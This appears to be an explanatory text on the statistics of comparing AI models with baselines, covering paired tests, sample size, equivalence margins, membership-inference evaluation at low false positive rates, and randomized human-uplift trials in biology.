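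A brain decoder passed a test of this kind in *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings* (Tang et al., 2023). The decoder used brain scans of people listening to stories. A language model suggested continuations, and the decoder kept those that best fitted the scan. As a baseline, the same language model generated text without the scans. The decoded text was significantly closer to the real stories than the baseline text was, although it usually captured the gist rather than the exact words. Decoders trained on other people's scans did barely better than chance, which is further evidence that the information came from the listener's own brain.

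### How to design a blind baseline

1. **Name the source.** Write down exactly what is supposed to leak the information, such as a model, a set of tables or a recording. If the claim is that people are harmed by having their records included, the source is each person's own record, and the baseline is an attack on people whose records were left out.

2. **List what else the attacker has.** Give all of it to the blind guesser, including public statistics, labelled examples and any background knowledge the attack relies on. Check that none of it comes from the source, as the block's most common race did in the census simulation.

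3. **Randomize if possible.** Let chance decide which texts or records go in before anyone trains the model or publishes the data. Remove duplicates first. If it is too late for that, match the groups as closely as possible and treat the result as less certain.

4. **Try to beat the test without the source.** Start with dates, lengths, formatting and word counts. Then run the full attack with noise, mismatched recordings or a model that never saw the data.

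5. **Count successes in the same way.** Use the same matching rule and the same false positive rate for the attack and the baseline.

6. **Look for what the source adds.** Report both scores and the difference between them, then check whether the attack and the blind guesser together do better than the blind guesser alone. Repeat the comparison for the people whom the blind guesser gets wrong.

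## Measuring the gap between a model and its baseline

Suppose a model is right about 67% of 1,000 people and a simple formula is right about 65%. Another 1,000 people would give slightly different scores. The *standard error* measures how much a result typically varies by chance from one sample to another. If an evaluator had tested the two methods on separate groups of 1,000, the standard error of the gap would be

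√(0.67 × 0.33 / 1,000 + 0.65 × 0.35 / 1,000) = 0.021

or 2.1 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, so it runs from −2.2 to 6.2 points. The gap is well within the noise.

This calculation, though, ignores that both methods are usually tested on the same people. If the group happens to contain many hard cases, both scores fall and the gap between them may hardly change. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) therefore recommends calculating the difference case by case, which gives a more precise estimate from the same data whenever the two methods tend to err on the same cases.

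### Counting the cases where only one method is right

For right-or-wrong answers, the standard paired test is McNemar's. It ignores the cases that both methods get right or both get wrong, because these don't help to show which method is better. Let *b* be the number of cases that only the model gets right and *c* the number that only the baseline gets right. If the two methods are equally accurate, each of these cases is like a coin toss, and

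*z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*)

will fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time. A result outside that range is *statistically significant* at the usual level.

The two scores alone are not enough to calculate *z*. Suppose the model gets 670 cases right and the formula 650. If the model is right wherever the formula is, plus 20 other cases, *z* is 4.5 and the model is almost certainly better. If instead the model alone is right on 110 cases and the formula alone on 90, *z* is only 1.4, and chance would produce a gap at least this large about 16% of the time. Evaluators should therefore publish *b* and *c*, or every answer.

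In the Broward County data, the workers' majority vote was right and COMPAS wrong about 163 defendants, while the reverse was true for 145. That gives a *z* of 1.03. If the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 30% of the time. The vote was 1.8 percentage points more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 5.2.

When *b* and *c* are small, the choice of formula matters. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) gives the example of 21 children tested for a lung problem before and after a transplant. Seven had it only afterwards and one only before. The formula above gives a 3.4% probability of a split at least this uneven, while the traditional exact test gives 7.0%. The paper recommends the "mid-*p*" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact result and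 here gives 3.9%. Its false-alarm rate never exceeded the intended 5% in the 9,595 scenarios checked, whereas the exact test was so strict that it often missed real differences.

All these versions assume that the cases are independent, but many tests include several photographs, posts or labels from each person. In a reading test that Miller describes, with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, accounting for the grouping of questions by passage tripled the standard error. Staab and colleagues' 1,066 labels came from at most 520 profiles, so a comparison using them should treat each profile, not each label, as the independent unit.

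Language models add another source of noise because they can give different answers to the same question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calculates how large a gap between two models must be to reach significance on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The gap must be 11 points if the scores are treated as independent, 8 points if they are paired, and between 2 and 4 points if they are paired and averaged over repeated answers. These figures are for typical pairs of language models, which tend to fail on the same problems. Pairing will probably help less when comparing a language model with a keyword script, because the two have less in common.

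### Resampling for AUC

AUC is not an average over individual cases, so it needs a different method, usually the *bootstrap*. The evaluator draws 1,000 people at random from the 1,000 in the test, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some appear several times and others not at all. The evaluator then calculates the difference between the model's AUC and the baseline's on this group. After a few thousand repetitions, the range covering the middle 95% of the differences is the 95% confidence interval. If people contributed several items each, the evaluator should draw people rather than items and keep each person's items together.

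An AUC can seem more precise than it is because it compares so many pairs. The invented model that searched 1,000 people for the 50 with a trait ranked 47,500 pairs, but the standard error of its 85% AUC is still about 3 points. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from having only 50 people with the trait.

The result can also depend on what the evaluator resamples. Bansak compared the workers' pooled AUC of 70.9% with statistical models in two ways. When he tested the models on many random sets of 1,000 defendants, the workers' score fell inside the models' 95% interval. When he always tested them on the workers' 1,000 defendants and resampled only the training data, it fell outside. The first method loses the advantage of comparing workers and models on the same defendants, and the second ignores uncertainty about whether the result would hold for other defendants. Resampling the workers'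 1,000 defendants and subtracting the two AUCs each time would avoid both problems.

### How many cases a small gap needs

*Power* is the chance that a test will detect a gap of a given size if it exists, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%. For a paired test at the usual 5% level, the number of cases needed is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *d* / *g*²

where *g* is the gap and *d* is the share of cases on which exactly one method is right. With a gap of 2 points and *d* at 20%, that is 7.84 × 0.20 / 0.0004, or about 3,900 cases.

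| Cases where only one method is right | Cases needed for a 2-point gap | Cases needed for a 5-point gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 980 | 160 |
| 10% | 2,000 | 310 |
| 20% | 3,900 | 630 |
| 30% | 5,900 | 940 |
| 45% | 8,800 | 1,400 |

The evaluator may not know *d* in advance, but *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives its limits for medical tests. *d* is at least as large as the gap itself and at most the value it would have if the two methods' errors were unrelated. For scores of 65% and 67%, *d* is between 2% and 45%. For COMPAS and the workers' vote, *d* was 31%, so confirming a true gap of 1.8 points would take about 7,500 defendants, slightly more than the whole Broward dataset contains.

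Researchers can use a pilot to estimate *d*, but not to decide how large a gap is worth detecting. *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models* began with a pilot of 30 intensive care cases, in which a specialized model got 72% of the diagnoses right and GPT-5.1 got 54%. The researchers therefore took 18 points as the smallest gap that would matter to doctors and calculated that they needed 156 cases. A smaller gap could also matter to patients. The pilot's figures are also inconsistent, because the specialized model alone was right in seven cases and GPT-5.1 alone in four, which is a gap of 10 points, not 18. Detecting a 10-point gap would take about 440 cases at the study's strict significance level.

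A test that is too small also exaggerates the gaps it finds, as Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) warn in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*. With 1,000 cases and *d* at 20%, a gap must be at least 2.8 points to be significant. If the true gap is 2 points, the test will detect it only about 29% of the time and will overstate it each time. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of the improvements they examined on popular language benchmarks came from tests with adequate power.

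The more baselines a model is compared with, the more likely it is that at least one gap will look significant by chance. *evalci* (2026) re-analyses a public comparison of language models and finds that a third of the gaps between models ranked next to each other are not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. A simple correction is to divide the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons, so an evaluator with five baselines would use a 1% level for each.

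### Showing that two methods are about equally good

Two methods can differ even when a test finds no significant difference between them. With only ten cases, the difference between almost any model and almost any baseline would not be significant. On the 268 research questions in *DRBENCHER* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 scored 20.1% and Gemini Flash 18.4%, which was not a significant difference. But if exactly one of the two was right on 10% of the questions, the test could reliably detect only gaps of more than about 5 points, so the models may be equally good or one may have a useful advantage.

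An *equivalence test* can provide evidence that two methods are about equally good. Before seeing the results, the evaluator chooses a margin, which is the largest gap that would be too small to matter, and then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the gap. If the whole interval lies within the margin in both directions, the methods are equivalent within that margin. The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two tests, one for each direction, each with a 5% chance of error.

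For COMPAS and the workers' vote, the 90% interval for the difference runs from 1.1 points in COMPAS's favour to 4.7 in the vote's favour. The two would be equivalent with a margin of 5 points but not with a margin of 3. The margin has to be chosen before seeing the interval, because choosing it afterwards would mean choosing the result. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) fixes its margins in advance. It also compares two samples of answers from the same model, where the true difference is zero, so finding a difference there would mean something is wrong with the method.

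Often only one direction matters. Someone who claims that a crowd can replace COMPAS only needs to show that the crowd is not much worse. Medical researchers call this a *non-inferiority* test. *Evaluation of different methods for the diagnosis of primary caries lesions*, a plan for a trial comparing a dental scanner with X-rays, uses a margin of 5 points. In the Broward data, the crowd would pass even with a margin of 2 points, because at the unfavorable end of the interval it is only 1.1 points worse than COMPAS.

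Showing that two methods are equivalent takes about as many cases as detecting a difference between them. If the methods perform equally well and *d* is 20%, an evaluator needs about 4,300 cases for an 80% chance of showing that they are within 2 points of each other. Halving that margin to 1 point quadruples the number of cases needed.

The margin should depend on how much harm a gap of that size could do. If a fraudster would use the model on 50,000 people, each extra point of accuracy means 500 more people correctly classified. If 1,000 more would be enough to justify restricting the model, the margin has to be below 2 points. For a stalker interested in one person, going from a 65% to a 67% chance of being right makes little difference, and a margin of 5 points might be reasonable. The margin should also be well below the baseline's own lead over the constant guess. If the baseline is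 a formula that beats the constant guess by 4 points, a 5-point margin could count the two as equivalent.

### What the model adds to the simple proxies

Even when a model and a baseline are equally accurate, a regression can test whether the model adds anything. For reoffending, it might be

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b*₁ × age + *b*₂ × prior convictions + *c* × model's score

where *p* is the predicted probability of reoffending. The evaluator fits the regression with and without the last term on one part of the data, then compares the two versions' predictions on people whom neither the regressions nor the model has seen. New cases are essential because an extra variable almost always improves the fit to the cases used for fitting, even if it is random noise.

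The result depends on how much the model's score overlaps with the proxies. Suppose the proxies' combined prediction and the model's score each correlate at .40 with the trait, so each alone explains 16% of the trait's variation. If the two correlate at .90 with each other, using both explains 17%, so the model adds almost nothing. If they correlate at .30, using both explains 25%.

Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang's results for predicting political orientation from laboratory photographs resemble the second case. Squaring the correlations shows that age, gender and ethnicity explained about 5% of the variance, the face about 4%, and both together about 10%, so the two sources barely overlapped.

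The evaluator should enter the proxies in a flexible form. The risk of reoffending does not fall by the same amount with each year of age, so a regression that assumes a straight line will miss some of what age can predict. A model's score that captures the curve will appear to add something new. Using age bands avoids this. Badly measured proxies can also make the score appear to add something new. This is a problem when the claim is that the model has found a new source of information, but not when an actor could get only those measurements anyway.

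The evaluator should compare AUCs or Brier scores as well as accuracy. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, accuracy barely showed the effect of adding ten facts about each person.

### Skill scores

Five points is a small improvement on a baseline of 50% but a large one on a baseline of 94%. A *skill score* takes this into account:

skill = (model − baseline) / (perfect − baseline)

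The skill score is 0 if the model matches the baseline, 1 if the model is perfect and negative if it is worse than the baseline. Finley's tornado forecasts were wrong 95 times, while always forecasting "no tornado" would have been wrong 51 times. His skill score for accuracy is therefore (51 − 95) / 51, or −0.86.

In the invented example of the forum users, the new language model got 334 of the 390 harder profiles right, last year's model got 325, and the constant guess got 290. The new model's skill is 44 / 100, or 0.44, relative to the constant guess, but only 9 / 65, or 0.14, relative to last year's model. A skill score therefore means little unless the report also names the baseline.

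The best achievable score may be below 100%. If it is 90%, a model that scores 85% against a baseline of 70% has a skill of 0.75, not the 0.50 that the usual formula gives. Skill scores are also unstable when the baseline is nearly perfect. If the baseline gets 98 of 100 cases right and the model gets 99, that one extra case raises the skill from 0 to 0.50.

### A few confident hits

Kosinski and Wang illustrate their AUC of 91% with a group of 1,000 men, of whom 70 are gay. The 100 men their classifier ranks as most likely to be gay include 47 who are. The top 30 include 23 gay men, and the top 10 include nine.

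They compare these figures only with random selection. A better comparison is a simple rule with the same AUC. For example, a yes/no feature found in 91% of gay men and 9% of straight men would also have an AUC of 91%, and it would pick out about 64 gay and 84 straight men. But it couldn't rank those 148 men, so anyone who wanted only ten names would have to choose among them at random.

| Men selected | Gay men found by the classifier | By the yes/no feature | By random selection | Classifier's false positive rate |
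| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 47 | 43 | 7 | 5.7% |
| 30 | 23 | 13 | 2 | 0.8% |
| 10 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 0.1% |

The two methods are almost equally good for someone who wants 100 names. A blackmailer who needs only ten would do far better with the classifier. A government that screened everyone might care most about how many people it wrongly accused, and at 100 names it would accuse more than 50 straight men with either method.

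The same figures weaken the objection that calling everyone straight would be more accurate than using the classifier. Calling everyone straight produces 70 errors, while calling only the classifier's top 30 gay produces 54 (seven straight men wrongly included and 47 gay men missed), so the classifier is more accurate at that cut-off.

The figure for the top ten is uncertain, since nine out of ten is compatible with a true precision from about 55% to nearly 100%. If the base rate were 1% instead of 7%, the observed precision of 90% would fall to about 55%.

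Performance at low false positive rates is a standard measure in security research. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) tested a simple attack based only on a model's loss for each image. The attack was right 60% of the time on equal numbers of members and non-members. But for the 1% of images it rated most likely to be members, it was right only 48% of the time, no better than chance. Its overall score came from recognizing non-members, and it was always right about the 1% it rated least likely to be members. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the share of members an attack finds at a false positive rate of 0.1% or lower.

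Two methods can have the same AUC but find very different shares of the training images at a low false positive rate. *ImpMIA* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2025) compared a new attack with a simple baseline that uses the size of the model's *gradients*, which show how training on an image would change the model. Both had an AUC of 81% on one set of images. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, which meant five or six false alarms for each method, the new attack found 2.76% of the 25,000 training images (about 690) and the baseline found 0.11% (about 28).

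The baseline's AUC was probably high because most of the non-members were easy to rule out. Of the 55,000 non-members, 50,000 came from other image collections. Someone who could only recognize those collections could exclude them and choose at random among the remaining 30,000 images, five-sixths of which were members. With five or six false alarms, that person would find about 28 members.

A result measured at a single low false positive rate is noisy because it depends on a handful of errors. *LeakBoost* (2026) also reports a *partial AUC*, which averages over several strict cut-offs by covering only the low false positive rates. Both measures need many people without the trait. Among the 930 straight men in Kosinski and Wang's example, a false positive rate of 0.1% means about one man is misclassified. To base the estimate on about ten errors, an evaluator would need to score both the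 model and the baseline on the same 10,000 people without the trait.

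## Control groups in studies of human uplift

The tests described so far mostly score a model's own answers. Many warnings about AI concern what people could do with a model, for example that it could help someone with no scientific training do something otherwise beyond them. *Uplift* is how much better people do with a model than with the tools they would otherwise have. To measure it, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model on the same tasks. The people without it are the *control group*, and their score is the baseline.

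Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a model may differ from those who don't, perhaps by being younger or better with computers. With random assignment, the groups can differ at the start only by chance, and the confidence interval accounts for that.

The most developed studies are in biology, because governments and AI companies worry that models could help untrained people make biological weapons.

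### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience of the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions, with no teacher and no written procedures. Three of the five tasks, the "core" tasks, represented the main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence, though all the materials were low-risk. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group had produced them.

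| Task | Succeeded with models | Succeeded with internet only | P value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 0.329 |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% | 0.059 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.752 |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% | 0.192 |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 0.290 |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.759 |

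The main outcome, which the researchers chose in advance, was completing all three core tasks. Four people with models and five without them did so. A one-sided test, which checks only whether the models helped, gave a P value of 0.759. This is the probability that the model group would get at least four of the nine completions if the models made no difference, not the probability that the models are useless.

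### What nine completions can show

The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 9.9 points in favour of the internet group to 6.9 points in favour of the model group. Hong and colleagues planned the trial to detect a rise from 19% to 40%, and the biologists and experienced forecasters they surveyed predicted 12% and 27%. The result is good evidence against gaps that large, at least for these participants and models over eight weeks of work.

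The trial is weak evidence against smaller gaps that might still matter. The interval just about allows for models doubling the completion rate from 6.6% to about 13%. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a doubling would need about 320 people per group. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, points out that one or two lucky participants can swing a result based on so few successes. Two more completions in the model group would have put it ahead.

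The overall result also depends heavily on one task, assembling the DNA. In the model group, 14 people produced the virus but only 12 assembled the DNA, and only four completed every task. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, so a newer model that made fewer of these mistakes could change the main result even if it were no better at the other tasks.

Results for single tasks and steps are more favourable to the models. The model group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues conclude that models improved performance on this task, which is plausible but not firmly established. The difference in success rates was not quite significant. It became significant (80% against 62%, P = 0.025) when they counted only the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, but attendance may depend on how well the work is going.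 They also tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests.

The researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps and found that, for 21 of them, a larger share of the model group than of the control group completed the step. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the steps in each task follow in sequence. A group that gets more people started will tend to stay ahead at every later step, even if the model gives no further help.

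The team fitted one statistical model to all five tasks and estimated that access to AI models multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is better treated as a guide for the next trial than as a finding. The most reasonable reading is that mid-2025 models probably helped novices a little in the laboratory but did not transform what they could do.

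Smaller trials can show even less. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which three of five novices with ChatGPT completed a three-day procedure on their first attempt, compared with one of five with the internet alone. If ChatGPT made no difference, a result at least this favourable to it would occur by chance about 26% of the time. The pilot was more useful for finding out what goes wrong. An early version of the set-up used a model with visual and audio input, which repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button that the equipment did not have.

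### Biology questions on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found much greater uplift with models from the same period. Participants answered difficult biology questions or wrote code. Ten people without science degrees answered the written questions, and 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds did the longer tasks. Most of the 47 did only one task.

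The paper's abstract describes novices with models as 4.16 times "more accurate" than the control group, but 4.16 is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy was about 5% in the control group and just over 17% with models, or about three and a half times as high. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with models. On a test about human pathogens, they scored 10.4% and 41.3%.

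The ratios are hard to interpret because the control scores were so low. To get a virology question right, people had to select all the true statements from a list and no false ones. Someone choosing at random would be right about 6% of the time with four statements, and less often with more. The control group may therefore have done little better than guessing on some questions. When a baseline is this low, a few lucky answers can greatly change the ratio, so the gap in percentage points is more informative.

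The ten people who did the written questions gave nearly 400 answers, which is plenty for comparing questions, but ten people is a small sample for generalizing about novices. Each person alternated between working with and without models in a fixed order, so a difference in talent between two groups couldn't distort the result. But this isn't random assignment, and anything people learned from a model could help them on the next question they answered without one.

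Novices with models also outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. They got 27.7% on the virology test, against 22.2% for experts, and 41.3% on the pathogen test, against 31.0%. Experts did better on molecular biology, with 32.5% against 25.3%. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no models, while novices had up to an hour and a half. The comparison therefore shows that novices with a model can match experts who have no model and less time. It would be worth also testing experts with the same time as novices, and experts with models.

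The kind of task is a better explanation for the difference between the two studies than the age of the models, because novices in both studies used models such as OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. A novice can simply copy a model's complete answer to a written question, but in a laboratory the novice still has to keep cells alive. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

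Time probably matters too. With 156 hours and unlimited attempts, people who only have the internet can find a good video, fail, and try again. Someone with 90 minutes and no feedback has much less chance to catch up. Models may therefore do more to speed people up than to help them do things they otherwise couldn't, which would fit the earlier successes at growing cells. The scoring widened the difference further, since the laboratory trial's main outcome required success at three hard tasks in a row, while the computer study counted every correct answer.

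One of Zhang and colleagues' tests shows how much the control group's resources matter. On a long virology task, they gave everyone the key scientific paper. The control group scored 58% and the model group 53%, not a significant difference. The researchers suggest that much of a model's value on such tasks comes from finding the right source. That is a reasonable guess, but only 15 people did this task, and the instructions accidentally omitted part of what graders were looking for.

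### Comparing experts with themselves

One criticism of both studies is that novices are the wrong people to test. Experts know what to ask a model and can recognize a bad answer, so they should benefit from a dangerous capability before novices do. If companies wait for a trial to show that novices can succeed, they may learn of the danger only after experts can exploit it. Groups that seek weapons can include such people. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with scientific training.

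The argument for testing novices is that they far outnumber experts. Even if each novice is much less likely to succeed, a small increase in that chance could affect more potential attackers than a large increase for experts. A company that worries about both groups needs a trial for each.

Trials with experts are harder to run. In lessons published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, one of the people who ran the laboratory trial says that experts are hard to recruit and that success in original research is hard to define. Experts also vary greatly, so one group may do better only because it happens to include more people with 20 years of experience.

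A *crossover* trial reduces this problem by comparing each expert with themselves. Each expert does one task with a model and another, equally hard task without it. Researchers randomize which condition comes first and which task is done with the model. Suppose experts' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the same person's scores on the two tasks correlate at 0.7. To estimate uplift with a standard error of 4 points, a trial with separate groups needs 100 experts, while a crossover trial needs only 15.

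The saving depends on the first task not affecting the second. An expert who learns a useful technique from the model in the first task will still know it when working without the model in the second, which makes the control condition look better and the uplift look smaller. Using tasks from different areas of biology would help, though their difficulty would be harder to match. Fifteen experts are also too few to represent experts in general, even if the trial measures their own uplift precisely.

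### What the control group may use

Search engines now put AI answers above the results, so a control group with an ordinary browser is using a language model, and "internet access" no longer describes a control group clearly. Hong and colleagues blocked these answers and every chatbot they knew of, on both the devices and the network. Zhang and colleagues told participants to use Google's "Web" tab, which shows only links, so their control group depended more on participants following instructions.

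Whether to block AI answers in the control group's search results depends on the claim being tested. Comparison with a control group that sees no AI answers measures the total effect of language models. Comparison with a group using an ordinary search engine, including its AI answers, measures what a chatbot adds for someone who already gets AI help without asking for it. The second figure will usually be smaller, and readers can't tell which was measured if a report gives only "uplift over the internet".

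The same applies to older models and to open models, which anyone can download and run. If a new model raises accuracy by 12 points over search alone, and last year's free model raises it by 10, releasing the new one adds about 2 points. This is the marginal risk that Kapoor and Bommasani proposed measuring. Measuring both gains requires three groups: one with search alone, one with search and the older model, and one with search and the new model.

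Restrictions unrelated to AI can also make a control group artificially weak. In the laboratory trial, participants could read online forums but could not post questions or email anyone. This kept experts from doing the work for them, but a real novice could ask for help. Letting both groups ask for help would make the trial more realistic, and access to the model would still be the only difference between them. It would also make the results noisier, because one participant might happen to find a generous expert.

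### Time, pay, training and broken rules

Both groups need the same time limit. A short limit favours the group with the model, since reading search results takes longer than reading one answer. Zhang and colleagues let people stop early if they had made no progress for half an hour. That rule probably affects the control group more, because people without a model are more likely to get stuck.

Pay can also affect how hard participants try. Zhang and colleagues paid the people who answered written questions $28 an hour regardless of their scores. They argue correctly that this removed the incentive to cheat, but it also removed an incentive to spend another hour searching. A bonus for accuracy would restore that incentive but also make cheating more tempting, so a trial that offers one needs better monitoring.

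Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training in using language models before assigning them to groups, so no one could drop out of the training because of their group. The training may still have been insufficient. Two-fifths of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a cell culture might have helped a model spot a problem. METR's article gives this as a reason why such trials could understate what models make possible. But people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, so more training might not have improved the results. The control group should also be trained to search scientific databases and find good videos, or the trial will partly measure the effect of training.

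Some people in the control group will use a model anyway. If a share *c* of them do, and benefit as much as the model group, then

measured uplift = (1 − *c*) × true uplift

so if 30% cheat, a true uplift of 10 points will look like 7. In the laboratory trial, four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted using AI tools occasionally, in at most a quarter of their sessions. Even if a few others kept quiet, this would hardly change the result. An online trial has a much bigger problem, because people working at home can open a chatbot on their phone.

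The main analysis should keep everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, including people who cheated and people in the model group who never open the model. People may cheat because they are struggling, so excluding them could make their group look better by removing struggling participants from that group alone. The evaluator can then repeat the analysis without the people who cheated, as Hong and colleagues did, and report whether the conclusion changes.

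Participants also know which group they are in, since no one has found a convincing placebo for a chatbot. Those without a model may try less hard because they feel disadvantaged. Asking participants about their effort and frustration gives some warning of this. The laboratory trial did so, and its two groups reported similar levels of both.

### The model working alone

In Zhang and colleagues' study, models alone often scored higher than novices using models. The clearest case was the molecular biology test, where a model alone scored 49.2% and novices with models scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%. Novices evidently rejected some correct answers or asked the wrong questions.

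Novices with access to models scored 25% on molecular biology, but a novice who pasted in each question and copied the model's answer could have scored about 49%. Without the model's own score, an evaluator would conclude that access gets a novice to 25%. When a model can complete a task by itself, evaluators therefore need to test the model alone as well, and the higher of the two scores is the better guide to what someone could achieve.

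The exception in the study was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. Novices with models scored 27.8% on it, and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that working with a model is especially useful on open-ended questions. The evidence is thin because they used only 18 of the questions, so 27.8% is five correct answers. They also stopped using the test early because some participants had found the questions online.

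A model's score alone can also be too low. On the long virology task, two of the four models refused most or all of the requests, and the researchers scored each refusal as zero. Someone determined to get an answer would switch to a model that did not refuse.

### Which year to compare with

If companies always compare a new model with the best tools already available, a large total increase in risk can go unnoticed. Suppose a company acts only when a new model raises people's scores by at least 5 points. If each of five models in a row adds 3 points, none will reach the threshold, but together they add 15. Companies can avoid this problem by comparing every new model with the tools that were available on a fixed date.

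OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out when the company's models need stronger safeguards. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches the "High" level if it gives novices meaningful help "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021", the year before ChatGPT appeared. For AI research, the baseline is what OpenAI's own researchers could do in 2024. For hacking, the High level refers to removing "existing bottlenecks" and gives no year.

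That wording may change. In May, OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but in August, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company was revising it. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that a model called Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking, and still linked to the April 2025 update. Anyone who cites the 2021 comparison should say which version of the framework it comes from.

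Not all other developers use a fixed date. The policy with the "material uplift" threshold, for instance, compares a model with other publicly available research or tools and gives no year. As those tools improve, a new model has to be more capable to cross the same threshold. Two companies whose AI-assisted groups perform equally well could reach opposite conclusions because only one gave its control group a free chatbot.

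A fixed date also has problems, because nobody can give a control group the internet of 2021. Search engines have changed, newer web pages include text written by AI, and participants may have learned things from chatbots before the trial began. Researchers can come close by turning off AI answers and limiting searches to pages published before 2022. The laboratory trial turned off AI answers but didn't limit searches by date, so its control group was probably somewhat stronger than OpenAI's wording requires.

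Once one model clearly exceeds the 2021 baseline, nearly every later model will too, so deciding whether releasing a particular model makes things worse requires a comparison with what is available now. It makes sense to report both comparisons, because the first measures how much AI has raised the total risk and the second measures how much of that increase comes from the new model.

Besides a date, a threshold needs to specify who counts as a novice and how many novices a model must enable. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with "a basic relevant technical background". The people who answered Zhang and colleagues' written questions had mostly studied subjects such as English, film and psychology, so they did not meet that definition, while half the participants in the laboratory trial were studying biological sciences. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also argues that the threshold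 leaves unclear whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. A trial cannot show that a model is below such a threshold until someone chooses a number.

The laboratory trial was also slow and expensive. METR's article reports that it cost $1.9 million and that four major models were released while it was running. Participants received at least two of them partway through. The paper appeared six months after the trial ended. The article proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether quicker tests are still a good guide, instead of running one for every release.

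### A trial for the parent example

Inference tasks are much cheaper to study, because people can do them at a desk in a few hours. In the invented example of the forum profiles, the new language model and volunteers with a search engine did about equally well, but no volunteer used the model. The evaluator now runs a trial to test whether the model would help a fraudster who has a search engine but no language model. To measure only what the new model adds to last year's free one, the evaluator would give both groups last year's model and change nothing else.

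| Method | Tools | Profiles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keyword script | Phrases such as "my son" | About 1,500, to remove those that give the answer away |
| 120 people with search | Search engine without AI answers | 20 each |
| 120 people with search and the model | The same search engine and the new model | 20 each |
| Model alone | One prompt, written using other profiles | All 600 in the trial |

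The profiles are new, and their writers have agreed to take part and said whether they have children. The script removes every profile that contains one of its phrases. The evaluator then randomly picks 300 parents and 300 people without children from the rest. The evaluator needs to start with 1,500 profiles because about one in five in the original example came from a parent who used none of the phrases.

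All 240 participants get an hour of training in search and in using language models before being randomly assigned to a group. They then use their group's tools to judge ten practice profiles with answers and 20 test profiles without answers, with up to six minutes for each. They work on laptops that block other chatbots and record what they use. Participants earn $25 an hour for four hours, or $24,000 in total, plus a bonus that rises with accuracy. Four people in each group judge each profile. The model stays the same throughout, even if the company releases a better one.

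The main measure is the share of test profiles that people get right. Half the profiles belong to parents, so giving the same answer for every profile scores 50%. The evaluator also reports recall and the false positive rate, which readers can use to work out precision for a population where parents are rarer.

The margin is 5 points because the evaluator has decided that a smaller increase would not help this fraudster enough to justify restricting the model.

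To check that the trial is large enough, the evaluator has to allow for differences between people and between profiles. The standard error of the uplift is approximately

√(2 × (*s*² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*)/*n* + *t*²/*k*)

where *n* is the number of people per group, *m* the number of profiles each person judges and *k* the total number of profiles. The other values come from a small pilot. Here *p* is the share of answers people get right (0.75), *s* is how much people differ in skill (a standard deviation of 0.06), and *t* is how much the model's benefit differs between profiles (0.30). This gives 1.9 points. Treating all 4,800 answers as independent would have given 1.25, which is much too optimistic.

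With a standard error of 1.9 points, a 90% confidence interval extends about 3.1 points on either side of the estimate. If the model gives people no uplift, the trial has an 83% chance of ruling out an uplift of 5 points.

| 90% interval for uplift | Conclusion |
| --- | --- |
| Entirely below 5 points | Any help is too small to matter for this fraudster |
| Entirely above 0, and reaching 5 or more | The model helps, and the help may be large enough to matter |
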